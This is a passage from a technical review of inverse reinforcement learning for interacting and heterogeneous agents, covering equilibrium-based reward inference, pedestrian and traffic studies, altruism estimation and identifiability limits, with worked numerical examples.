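Newer mean-field methods mostly improve the mathematics and keep the assumption that agents are alike. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) hold the population's observed distribution fixed and fit a maximum causal entropy policy that must leave this distribution unchanged when everybody follows it. In simulations of malware and of consumer choice, the resulting policies closely matched the original behaviour. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) takes a similar approach with rewards that are not limited to a short list of features. Both papers fit one policy to the whole population, so neither can represent a consumer who follows the crowd alongside one who avoids it.

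Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticise this assumption in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, noting that taxi drivers differ in how they value a trip's distance, starting point and destination. Their method adds a hidden variable for such preferences, and a neural network estimates its value from a driver's trajectory, much as a mixture model estimates a driver's type. Each value of the variable has a separate mean-field game, with its own reward and population of drivers. This keeps the theory simple, but a driver in the model responds only to drivers who share her preferences, whereas real taxi drivers compete for passengers with all the other drivers around them.

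Analysts can also estimate the degree of cooperation. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) use a model with an altruism parameter that ranges from purely self-interested to fully cooperative agents. They infer this parameter together with the agents' cost of labour from noisy observations, and report accurate results in their experiments. Traffic on the river road alone would not be enough to estimate altruism, because selfish drivers who hate crowds and altruistic drivers who mind them half as much would produce the same traffic. An analyst would need other evidence, such as how much a driver would pay to avoid a crowded road when her choice affected nobody else.

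Research on predicting how pedestrians and vehicles move makes a similar simplification, even where it does not infer rewards. Hu, Liwang and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that most mainstream models for generating trajectories use the same parameters for all kinds of agent. Their model learns separate parameters for each kind of relationship, such as a robot's response to a pedestrian or a pedestrian's response to a robot. But two pedestrians still share parameters, even if one always waits for the robot to stop and the other never does.

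## Estimating a separate reward for each interacting agent

When someone late for a train meets someone out for a stroll in a narrow corridor, each affects the other's path, but they want different things. To infer both rewards, an analyst has to fit separate reward weights for each person while modeling their interaction. Most methods for this build on the logit equilibrium, which described the two movers who could not anticipate each other's pushes. Those movers each pushed only once, but walkers and drivers take many steps, and each step changes what everyone can do next.

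### Logit equilibrium over time

Let r_i be the reward of agent i, which can depend on everybody's actions. In a logit equilibrium, three equations hold for every agent:

Q_i(s, a_i) = average of [r_i(s, a_i, the others' actions) + V_i(s′)]

V_i(s) = log Σ exp Q_i(s, a_i), summed over agent i's actions

π_i(a_i | s) = exp(Q_i(s, a_i) − V_i(s)).

The first line averages over the next state s′ and the other agents' actions, which follow their own policies, but the equations otherwise match the soft Bellman equations. With a single agent, there are no other agents to average over, so the logit equilibrium is the maximum causal entropy policy. With two agents, each one's policy appears in the other's equations, so the analyst has to solve for both together.

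Mehr, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, adapt this idea to continuous positions and actions. They use costs instead of rewards and call the result an entropic cost equilibrium. They prove that it is a Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each agent also receives a bonus for the entropy of her own policy. (In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only her own policy.) Each agent could have her own inverse temperature, but the researchers set them all to 1. This loses no generality, because rescaling an agent's weights has the same effect as changing her inverse temperature.

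At each moment the agents choose their actions independently. For example, a walker knows how likely the other person is to step left, but not whether that person is about to do so.

### Solving for everyone's behaviour

Suppose the first mover has a weight of 1 on effort and 3 on drift, as before, while the second has a weight of 1 on each. The sofa starts a known distance d off its line. On average, the first mover makes up three quarters of whatever distance she expects the second to leave, and the second makes up half of what he expects her to leave:

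m1 = 0.75 × (d − m2)

m2 = 0.5 × (d − m1).

In the solution, she makes up 60 per cent of the distance and he makes up 20 per cent. If someone with the same weights as her takes his place, each of them makes up 43 per cent. She now pushes less although her weights have not changed, so an analyst who ignored her partner would wrongly conclude that she had started to care less about the sofa.

Mehr and colleagues solve the same kind of problem over many steps. They begin with games in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and actions, plus random noise, and all costs are quadratic. Each agent's policy at each step is then a bell curve whose centre depends linearly on the state. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, the agents' average actions solve a set of linear equations like the pair above. Substituting the solution gives each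 agent's expected future cost, which is again quadratic, so the same calculation works for the step before. The centres of the bell curves are the actions perfectly rational agents would take, and imperfect rationality only adds spread around them.

Real costs, such as the discomfort of passing close to a stranger, are rarely quadratic. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess at everyone's paths, replaces the costs near those paths with quadratic ones, and solves the simplified game. It then moves the paths part of the way towards the solution and repeats the process until they stop changing. Like the Laplace approximation for a single agent, this method describes behaviour only near one set of paths.

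### One agent's weights at a time

To infer the weights, Mehr and colleagues put this solver inside a loop:

1. Average each agent's features over the demonstrations, and choose starting weights for everybody.
2. Solve the game for the current weights, sample joint trajectories from the solution, and average the first agent's features over them.
3. Adjust the first agent's weights by the difference between her observed and expected features.
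4. Solve the game again, since her new weights change how everyone behaves, and adjust the next agent's weights.

The loop continues through the agents, as many times as necessary, until the weights settle.

If the other agents' policies stayed fixed, the third step would follow the gradient of that agent's log-likelihood. But the others respond to that agent's new weights, so the guarantee of a single peak, which holds for one agent, no longer applies. In the researchers' simulations, the weights still settled at the same values regardless of the starting weights or the order of the agents.

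The sofa example shows that this need not happen. Both movers experience the same drift, so the data give only three feature averages (her effort, his effort and the drift) for estimating four weights. Suppose the sofa starts 1 unit to either side of its line. The true weights fit the averages, but so do two movers with identical tastes, who mind drift 3.3 times as much as effort, if he is nearly three times as reliable as she is. The analyst can rule out this second explanation by checking how each mover's push depends on the starting distance, because movers with identical tastes would each push the sofa 43 per cent of the way back to its line. The loop uses only the averages, so it cannot rule this explanation out.

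### Simulated walkers and highway merges

Mehr and colleagues first tested the method on two or three simulated agents that crossed an open space to separate goals without colliding. The features were distance from the goal, closeness to other agents and effort, and each agent weighted them differently. The learner received 200 demonstrations.

One method used for comparison was Levine and Koltun's single-agent method, which the researchers applied to each agent in turn while treating the others as obstacles. Another was a game-based method that infers objectives from noisy observations. The researchers used each method's weights to simulate the agents from new starting positions and compared the resulting features with those that the true weights produce. The new method came closest with both two and three agents. The test favoured the new method because the demonstrations came from the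 same equilibrium model that it assumes.

On a laptop, the fit took about 2 hours for two agents and 26 hours for three. Most of the computation is in solving the game repeatedly. Each solver iteration took 9.5 milliseconds with two agents and 63 with three. The single-agent method was also slow, taking about 24 hours even after the researchers had cut the demonstrations into shorter pieces to make it feasible.

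They also used recordings of real traffic from a highway on-ramp in China. Each of the 87 merges involved a merging car, the leading car it pulled in behind, and the following car that had to let it in. The merges lasted 6.3 seconds on average. The researchers fitted nine weights for the merging car and nine for the following car, and treated the leading car as an obstacle that did not react to the other two.

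The fitted model predicted the cars' positions over 5 seconds much more accurately than the single-agent method did. It did about as well as the intelligent driver model, a formula that traffic engineers designed by hand to describe how cars follow one another, which the researchers had tuned to the same data. All three methods predicted the distances between cars about equally well, but less accurately than the positions. An analyst who only wants to predict this kind of traffic could use the formula, which is much simpler. The inferred weights would be more useful where no such formula exists.

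The method fitted one set of weights to the 87 merging drivers and another to the 87 drivers behind them. It therefore estimated a separate reward for each role rather than for each person. A timid driver and a pushy one who both joined from the ramp were given the same weights.

### A crowded campus crossing

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) applied Mehr and colleagues' approach to pedestrians. They argue that a single reward cannot describe a dense crowd, because some people care more about avoiding collisions and others about arriving quickly.

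The solver needs a model of how actions change positions, which is harder to specify for a pedestrian than for a car. Chandra and colleagues assumed that people walk at constant velocity, which made the solver fail. In the equilibrium model, the variance of an action is roughly one divided by the curvature of the cost. The curvature is close to zero along straight, steady paths, so a small error can change its sign. A curvature of 0.01 gives a variance of 100, but −0.01 gives −100, and a variance can't be negative.

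They fixed this by adding an amount to the variances on the diagonal of each agent's covariance matrix until the matrix was usable again. They call this a trade-off between tractability and rationality, and say that it reduces the randomness in the agents' behaviour, although adding a positive amount to a variance would normally increase it. They chose the amount by rule of thumb and leave open how much it changes the predicted behaviour.

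To test the method, they used a laser scanner to record pedestrians at a busy university intersection and named the dataset Speedway. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and real positions, over the whole path and at its end.

| Method | Speedway, whole path | Speedway, end | Six datasets, whole path | Six datasets, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent maximum entropy | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
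| Best neural network on Speedway | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Separate rewards in a game | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

On Speedway, separate rewards reduced the single-agent errors by 35 and 25 per cent. Chandra and colleagues claim a more than twofold improvement on this dataset in the abstract, and they kept the claim in the 2025 conference version, which has the same table. The averages over all six datasets do show an improvement of that size.

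The gain was smaller on Speedway than on the other five datasets, which are sparser. The argument about dense crowds predicts the opposite. The way the researchers built the dataset may explain this. They had 20 usable tracks, five in each of four directions. For each of four sets of three directions, they combined one track per direction in every possible way, which gave 4 × 5³ = 500 scenes. This procedure doesn't ensure that the three people in a scene were ever at the intersection together. If they weren't, they were not reacting to one another, so the scene contains no real interaction for a model to capture.

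The recombination also makes the test easier. Each track appears in 25 scenes of any set that includes its direction. The researchers trained on 60 per cent of the data and tested on the other 40 per cent. If they split the data by scene, nearly every track in the test scenes would also have appeared in training.

### Two changes at once

Even with ideal data, the crowd study could not measure the harm of assuming that pedestrians have the same preferences. The single-agent fit gives everyone the same weights and does not model how people respond to each other. The new method changes both, so comparing the two methods does not separate the effect of one change from the effect of the other.

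| | Others do not respond | Others respond in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | Single-agent fit in Chandra and colleagues | Not tested |
| Separate weights | Obstacle fit in Mehr and colleagues | The new method in both studies |

Mehr and colleagues' comparison comes closer to isolating one change, because both of their fits use separate weights. It suggests that modelling the response helps, although the two methods also differ in their approximations and in the length of the demonstrations. Measuring the effect of shared weights alone would require running the untested combination, a game-based fit with one set of weights for everybody.

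### Keeping left or keeping right

A game can have several logit equilibria for the same rewards. Suppose two people walk towards each other, and each gets a reward of 4 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 if they bump. There is one equilibrium in which each keeps right 98 per cent of the time, and another in which each keeps left that often. In a third, each chooses either side with equal probability, because neither side is better against someone who does the same.

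An analyst who sees people pass successfully 96 per cent of the time needs the solver to find one of the first two equilibria. If it keeps returning the third, the model will predict a bump in half of all encounters whatever the weight, so the loop will raise the weight on passing without limit and greatly overstate how much people want to avoid bumping into each other. Mehr and colleagues' solver finds an equilibrium near its initial guess at the paths, so basing that guess on the recorded paths should reduce this risk.

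### Fitting each agent against the others' habits

In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) first estimate every agent's policy from the data. They then run an ordinary single-agent fit for each agent, with the other agents following their estimated policies, so they don't have to solve the game. In the walkers' case, they would fit the first walker's reward by assuming that the other person usually keeps right.

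This resembles the obstacle model, but it holds fixed the other agents' policies instead of the paths they took, so an agent in the model doesn't foresee anyone's random deviations. Fu and colleagues prove that the observed behaviour is approximately a Nash equilibrium under the rewards they infer, whether or not the game has other equilibria. If the estimated policies are slightly wrong, the bound on the resulting error grows linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with the planning horizon.

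The method worked well in Keep-Away, a game in which one simulated agent tries to reach a landmark while another pushes it away. The learned behaviour was close to an equilibrium under the true rewards, and Fu and colleagues judged it about equal to the behaviour learned by two other methods, one of which needed an equilibrium solver.

But a reward that explains an agent's behaviour towards one partner can fail to explain its behaviour towards another. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for the same intersection. Going straight while the other swerves brings a small gain, and a crash brings both a large loss. The researchers supplied demonstrations in which the first driver always swerved and the second always went straight. Under the inferred rewards, the first driver prefers swerving and the second prefers going straight, whatever the other does. These rewards fit the demonstrations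 perfectly, but if the second driver started to swerve, the real first driver would go straight, while a driver with the inferred reward would keep swerving.

An auction experiment measured how much such mistakes reduce a bidder's earnings. Four simulated bidders competed for an item, and the program inferred the first bidder's reward. The researchers then lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1, which made it easier for the first bidder to win. With the true reward, she would have earned 0.464 on average. With an inferred reward represented by a neural network, she earned 0.366, slightly less than the 0.386 she got by repeating her old strategy. When the program had to infer only one number, her average valuation of the item, she earned 0.458. This simpler model did better because it excluded rewards that fit only the original opponents, but the approach works only if the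 analyst knows the right form for the reward.

### Adversarial methods for several agents

Adversarial methods also extend to several agents, using a separate discriminator for each agent and training all the policies together. As with a single agent, the analyst needs no formula for how actions change the state, so these methods suit problems too complicated for Mehr and colleagues' solver.

An analyst who uses an adversarial method still has to choose an interaction model, because these methods depend on the equilibrium. According to Fu and colleagues, the best-known version that recovers rewards, by Yu and co-authors, requires the game to have only one equilibrium. Mehr and colleagues note that this version also allows agents' simultaneous actions to be correlated, which their own equilibrium rules out. For the movers, correlation would mean that the partners can anticipate each other's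 random pushes.

### Levels of reasoning

In an equilibrium, everyone correctly predicts how everyone else tends to behave. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, argue that people rarely reason that far. They also criticise studies that decide in advance which driver leads and which follows, because such studies give each modelled driver access to the other's actual path.

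Their alternative assigns each agent a level of reasoning, which can differ between agents. A level-0 agent is short-sighted. A level-1 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and responds noisily to that, a level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

Suppose two movers both have the original weights of 1 on effort and 3 on drift. The first ignores her partner and corrects 75 per cent of the sofa's distance from its line. The second expects this, so he corrects 75 per cent of what remains, or about 19 per cent of the original distance. An equilibrium model can match these pushes exactly, but only if her inferred weight on drift is 12 times her weight on effort, instead of the true 3 times. In equilibrium she would have allowed for his push, so her failure to do so appears as a stronger dislike of drift. The inferred weights for the second mover are correct because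 he did predict her push.

Tian and colleagues infer reasoning levels and rewards together. Given the current reward weights, the program computes each agent's policy at each level. It starts each demonstration with all levels equally likely, and after every action it raises the probability of the levels that made that action more likely. It then adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations more probable, averaged over the levels. This works like a mixture model whose types differ in reasoning instead of preferences.

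In tests on real driving data, the method explained drivers' behaviour better than the methods it was compared with, including one with preset leaders and followers. The better fit does not prove that the inferred levels are real, since extra flexibility helps any model fit data. The method also still treats agents as alike in some ways, because it supposes that each agent assumes the others are exactly one level below her and as reliable as she is. It also keeps each agent's level fixed throughout an encounter, so it cannot represent a driver whose level changes when she looks up from her phone halfway through a merge.

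### Beliefs about the other person

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) studies teams whose members have never met and so cannot know each other's rewards, even if they reason well. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for explaining people's actions by their beliefs and wishes.

The analyst begins with a list of profiles, each a reward that a teammate might have. In a rescue mission, a searcher profile might give the most weight to searching for victims and a medic profile to treating them. As the mission goes on, the program updates what each person could have believed about the other. For example, one person might at first think the other is equally likely to be a searcher or a medic. If the other then heads for an unexplored room, which a searcher would do with probability 0.6 and a medic with probability 0.2,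 the belief becomes 75 per cent searcher and 25 per cent medic.

The program then runs a separate maximum-entropy fit for each person, assuming that her teammate behaves as she expects at that moment. The same person may therefore act differently early and late in the mission without any change in her reward. The fits need no equilibrium and can run in parallel.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated rescuers. It recovered their rewards whether or not the rescuers knew each other's goals, but only with suitable profiles. Profiles close to the teammates' real goals gave good results. Including profiles with the opposite goals stopped the fit from converging. An analyst studying real teams would therefore need a fair idea of the members' rewards to choose suitable profiles.

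*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) uses a simpler model for one person crossing paths with one robot. The person is in one of two behaviour modes, each with its own reward weights, depending on whether she thinks that she or the robot has priority. The probability of each mode equals her belief about the robot's intention, which depends on how the robot moves and on signals from a vibrating device she wears.

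This model can explain why one pedestrian waits and another steps out, even if they dislike collisions equally. The researchers estimated the weights from four people who each crossed the robot's path 64 times in each mode. They told the participants who had priority, so the program did not have to infer anyone's mode. The model uses the same two sets of weights for all four people and turns a given belief into the same behaviour for everybody. Che and colleagues suggest that a different link between belief and behaviour could represent people who are more willing to yield.

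Twelve people then walked past a robot that used the model to plan its movements and signals. When the robot meant to yield, they passed in front of it on more than 90 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent for a robot that only avoided collisions. When it meant to go first, they passed in front on about 10 per cent of trials, compared with 55 per cent for the collision-avoiding robot. Much of this effect came from the signals, since with movement alone people passed in front on 72 per cent of trials when the robot yielded and on 50 per cent when it did not. The study supports using beliefs to plan communication, but it provides little evidence about whether the inferred rewards are right.

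### Altruism as a quantity to estimate

The coordinated joint model assumes that people value each other's comfort as much as their own, while many game-based models leave other people's rewards out altogether. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate where each agent falls between these extremes, or beyond them. In a group of n agents, the reward that agent i acts on is

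R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' r),

where r_i is her own intrinsic reward and λ_i is her altruism. At λ = 0 she is selfish. At λ = 1 she gives the others' average reward as much weight as her own, and at λ = −1 she values harming them as much as helping herself. If two agents both have λ = 1, they share a single reward, as the coordinated joint model requires, although each still chooses her own actions.

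Observing an agent in one group may not be enough to separate the two parts. A chef who keeps passing onions to her colleague may enjoy preparing onions, or she may want to help him because he likes cooking soup. If she stops when her partner is someone who doesn't care about soup, the second explanation is more likely. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore observe each agent in at least two groups whose members behave differently enough. Forming such groups requires one more person than the group size, such as three chefs working in pairs.

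They tried two ways to infer the rewards. The direct method assumes that every group is in a logit equilibrium and has to solve for that equilibrium repeatedly. The two-stage method first estimates the agents' policies from the data, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a noisy best response to the others. Like Fu and colleagues' reduction, it needs no equilibrium solver.

The first test used random three-player games with 512 states. The four agents could form four groups of three. Every method received 200 trajectories in total. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1.

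| Method | Groups observed | Error in altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 4 | 0.024 |
| Two-stage | 1 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 |
| Inverse Q-learning for several agents | 1 | 0.855 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 3.313 |

The two-stage method did far better when it learned from several groups. The direct method did well with only one group here, probably because the simulated agents were in a logit equilibrium, but it was less reliable in four-player games. The two older methods learned from only one group, so the fairest comparison is with the other one-group results. Even then they did much worse, and the adversarial method did worse than guessing.

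The second test was a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked at a time. After inferring the chefs' intrinsic rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with a program whose altruism they could set. When the two-stage method inferred the rewards from all three pairs, the program behaved almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards, at altruism settings from hostile to very generous. With rewards from inverse Q-learning, making the program more altruistic did not help its partner and sometimes did harm, because the estimate of the partner's reward was wrong.

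A given reward can have more than one logit equilibrium, as in the example of the walkers who keep left or right, but Villin and Dimitrakakis write that the equilibrium is unique. Their identification argument therefore needs the extra assumption that the analyst knows which equilibrium the data come from. This problem affects the two-stage method less, because that method takes the other agents' behaviour from the data.

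The kitchen, with 3,420 states, was among the largest problems the method could handle without neural networks, and the method required exact knowledge of how actions changed the state. The agents also knew one another's intrinsic rewards and shared one inverse temperature, and each was equally altruistic towards all the others. No single value of λ could describe a chef who helps her friends and obstructs her rivals.

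## What the data can distinguish, and how to test for differences

An analyst who gives every agent her own weights, reliability, beliefs and altruism can explain almost any behaviour, usually in several ways. Observing more trips on the same roads cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same trips. Observing agents in new conditions resolves some of these ambiguities, but others remain whatever the analyst observes.

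### Strong tastes or steady choices

An agent's choices determine only the product of her inverse temperature and her reward weights. The inverse temperature also depends on the units of the features. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, point out that dividing every feature by a number and multiplying the inverse temperature by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

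The ratios between weights are not affected. Suppose separate fits for three drivers give these products:

| Driver | Per minute | Per turn | Minutes she would spend to avoid a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | −0.2 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Emma | −0.1 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Nina | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Clara's and Emma's route choices cannot show whether Clara is more reliable than Emma or cares twice as much about both minutes and turns. Nina's tastes differ from theirs, because no inverse temperature can change a ratio from 2 to 0.5.

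The analyst could fix the scale by setting the value of a minute to −1 for everyone. The inverse temperatures would then be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. But if Emma is only in less of a hurry than Clara, this convention makes her look careless.

### Rewards that cancel along the way

Potential shaping, the bonus that Skalse and Abate used in their counterexamples, assigns a number Φ to every state. In the soft Bellman equations, it lowers both V(s) and Q(s, a), for every action a, by Φ(s). The policy depends only on Q − V, so it does not change.

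In their paper on identifiability, Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a given policy. With an inverse temperature of 1, they are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero everywhere gives an agent who ignores the future and simply likes each action in proportion to the logarithm of how often she takes it. This explanation fits any policy that gives every action some probability. On a map with 100 junctions and three turns at each, there are 300 rewards to infer but only 200 independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per junction.

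These free numbers can make predictions wrong. In the small map used earlier, a driver can take a direct 15-minute road from home or turn left towards a junction with two onward roads. Suppose a fit adds 5 to the reward for turning left and subtracts 5 from each road out of the junction. These changes cancel on every route. Roadworks then send everyone who turns left on a detour that avoids the junction, so that they also need 15 minutes to reach work. Real drivers would split evenly, but the model predicts that 99.3 per cent will turn left, because it still adds the bonus of 5 for that turn and no longer subtracts 5 afterwards. If the analyst had attached the bonus to reaching the junction instead, the detour would have removed it.

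### A bad planner with the opposite reward

The discussion so far assumes that the analyst knows how an agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and show that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

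At least three explanations fit any agent's behaviour. The agent may have no preferences and a planner that always produces her actual behaviour. She may be greedy and receive a reward for each action she takes. Or she may receive a penalty for each of those actions and have a planner that seeks the largest penalty.

These three explanations can't be rejected as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, the three are among the simplest available, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of someone's tastes and biases is longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account adds almost nothing to its length, but gives the person the opposite preferences. Observing the person in more environments need not help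 either, because the two reversals cancel in all of them.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could give the true explanation the shortest program. It also allows planners that nobody would take seriously. A maximum-entropy fit excludes the reversed explanation by requiring a positive inverse temperature, which in effect assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that analysts need such assumptions, but argue that observation and a preference for simplicity cannot supply them. Moderate versions of the problem are harder to dismiss, such as whether a driver who always takes the slow road likes it or wrongly believes that it is fast.

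### Why did the pedestrian wait?

A pedestrian reaches a crossing as a car approaches. Stepping out saves her time worth 2 if the car brakes and gives her a fright worth −3 if it doesn't. She believes that four cars in five brake, so stepping out is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 more than waiting. With an inverse temperature of 1, she steps out 73 per cent of the time.

Another pedestrian steps out only 27 per cent of the time, which requires a difference of −1. She may be altruistic and value the driver's delay at −2.5. She may be cautious and value the fright at −13. Or she may expect only two in five cars to brake. Each explanation gives exactly −1, so records of ordinary encounters cannot distinguish between them.

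Two changes to the situation would reveal a difference. In the first, the car has already stopped. In the second, the pedestrian believes a sign that says four in five cars brake. The table shows how often she would step out.

| Explanation | Ordinary encounter | Car has stopped | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 27% | 38% | 27% |
| Cautious | 27% | 88% | 27% |
| Expects cars not to stop | 27% | 88% | 73% |

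An analyst who assumed one interaction model for all pedestrians would have put them all in one row before looking at the data. A town deciding whether to put up signs needs to know how many pedestrians are in each row.

### Several environments or discount factors

Comparing agents with different discount factors can also separate present from future rewards. Suppose a commuter can buy a coffee now or wait for a pastry at the next stop, with values x and y. With a discount factor of γ and an inverse temperature of 1, her log odds of buying the coffee are x − γy. Her choices give one equation with two unknowns, so a second commuter with the same x and y but a different γ is needed. If the log odds are −0.8 for a commuter with γ = 0.9 and 0 for one with γ = 0.5, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 2.

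Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two agents with the same reward reveal it up to an added constant if their discount factors, or the places their actions lead, differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to check whether they do, using a matrix built from the discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states. With two agents, the reward is identifiable if and only if the matrix's rank, which is its number of independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. With three agents, the rank must be one less than three times the number of states. Restricting the reward to a few features makes identification easier.

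*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failure in terms of reward shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward, data from both environments still cannot rule that reward out.

An analyst cannot recover some quantities, however many agents they observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that can depend on an exogenous variable, a variable that agents' actions do not affect. For example, a driver cannot choose the weather, so her choice of road does not reveal how much she enjoys sunshine itself. This gap does not matter until she can choose between a sunny town and a rainy one.

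In practice the situations must also differ substantially. If the commuters' discount factors were 0.90 and 0.88, an error of 0.05 in the difference between their log odds would change the pastry's inferred value by 2.5. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would change the value by only 0.125. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank itself is very sensitive to small errors, so an analyst who has only estimates of where actions lead may wrongly conclude that the condition holds.

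These results assume a shared reward, which is the main difficulty in applying them to a mixed population. If both commuters had a discount factor of 0.9 and the second valued coffee at 1.8 instead of 1, their choices would be the same as before. The analyst would mistake the second commuter's stronger taste for coffee as impatience. To identify the reward, she needs to know how the agents are related, but that relationship is in doubt.

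The theorem by Cao and colleagues offers a partial check. When agents have three or more actions in every state, two policies give many more equations than unknowns. If no reward satisfies all the equations, the agents cannot share a reward under the assumed model. Real data never satisfy the equations exactly, so the analyst has to judge whether the mismatch exceeds sampling error.

Repeated observations of one person avoid the problem if her tastes stay the same. One driver can provide several environments by using several road networks, or the same network before and after a closure. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can also help. If her reward is the same at every step and the analyst knows what the final state is worth to her, how her choices change as the deadline approaches can reveal the reward up to a constant. She must also be able to reach every state, and her actions must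 lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

### One opponent is not enough

In a game, other agents are part of the environment. Suppose Maya takes the river road on a random half of her mornings, and Leo knows her habit but not her choice that day. The two roads are equally good for him whether he hopes to meet her or avoid her, so he splits his trips evenly in both cases, and even a million mornings of observations would not reveal which he wants.

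Bergerault and colleagues use this kind of example to prove a general limit. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower responds noisily to it. The leader wants the follower to choose a particular action, just as Maya might want Leo to take the river road. She should always take it herself if he seeks her company and never take it if he avoids her. If the leader has used only one strategy in the past, whatever it was, two different follower rewards would produce identical data but require opposite strategies. So whatever method the leader uses, with at least one of these followers she has at least a 50% chance of falling short of her best result by more than a fixed amount.

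Maya can find out whether meeting her raises or lowers Leo's reward by 2 if she takes the river road every morning. He will then take it 88 per cent of the time if he likes her company and 12 per cent of the time if he does not.

Other researchers describe the whole set of rewards that fit the observed play, as Kim and colleagues did for imperfect demonstrators. According to Bergerault and colleagues, Freihaut and Ramponi (2026) showed that in games this feasible set may not even reveal whether the agents are cooperating or competing. The rewards that Fu and colleagues inferred in the game of chicken, for example, describe a cooperative game. Bergerault and colleagues also cite Barbara and co-authors (2026), who calculated how much data an analyst needs to estimate the feasible set accurately. She can see from an accurate estimate what remains unknown, but she must still choose a reward from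 the set before she can act.

### Choosing informative interactions

A leader who can vary her strategy can collect better data. If she uses only one strategy, a follower with two actions provides only one equation for his weights, and each new strategy can add another. In the algorithm by Bergerault and colleagues, she estimates the follower's weights by maximum likelihood after every response, then picks the strategy whose response she expects to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

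After K responses, the leader's loss from relying on the learned reward is at most roughly proportional to 1/√K, so four times as many responses halve the bound. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their guarantee requires an initial exploration period whose length grows exponentially with the follower's inverse temperature, because nearly certain choices provide little information. In their main experiment, the algorithm did about as well without this period.

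That experiment simulated rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules and the poachers among 23 places. The poachers' reward depended on the animals in a place, how well the patrol covered it, and the product of the two. Over 50 repetitions of up to 1,600 poacher decisions, the algorithm matched or outperformed almost every alternative. Its advantage over a maximum-likelihood fit to one fixed patrol strategy was small for the rangers' original goal and clearer when they received new goals. One fixed strategy could do fairly well here because 23 places give up to 22 equations for the reward's three weights.

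In a smaller game, only one of the leader's actions revealed anything about the follower. The algorithm found that action quickly, while leaders who chose at random wasted most of their turns. The algorithm's advantage grew with the number of useless actions.

The simulated follower was always the same agent. In a real park, Monday's patrol and Tuesday's may face different poachers, so the rangers could mistake a difference between poachers for a response to the schedule. Assigning schedules to days at random would reduce that risk, but the rangers would still learn a single reward pooled across poachers.

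In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (May 2026), the learner also learns from live encounters, but it chooses actions to earn reward rather than to gain information. An inner loop estimates the other agent's reward from the latest encounters by maximum likelihood. An outer loop adjusts the learner's strategy to increase the learner's own reward, and the new strategy produces new encounters. The table shows the total reward in a simulated navigation task with a robot and a human.

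| Method | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Both true rewards known | −20.2 | −13.0 |
| Interactive method | −21.1 | −13.2 |
| Assumes that both share one reward | −54.2 | −38.1 |
| Fit to demonstrations against the robot's initial behaviour | −101.5 | −41.4 |

Across four tasks, the interactive method came within 5 per cent of the benchmark that knew both rewards. The result suggests that assuming a common reward can hurt performance, although the researchers had to adapt the rival methods to a task they were not designed for.

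Total reward is a poor measure of whether the inferred reward is right. In another task, where a team tries to hide a target from an adversary, the team earned 13.1 using rewards fitted to fixed demonstrations, against 5.0 for the benchmark. Both sides acted on the inferred rewards, so the team probably did well because its adversary had learned the wrong goal.

### Testing whether agents differ

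Many analysts can neither choose the interactions nor build new roads. They can still test whether a pooled fit is adequate for the records they have:

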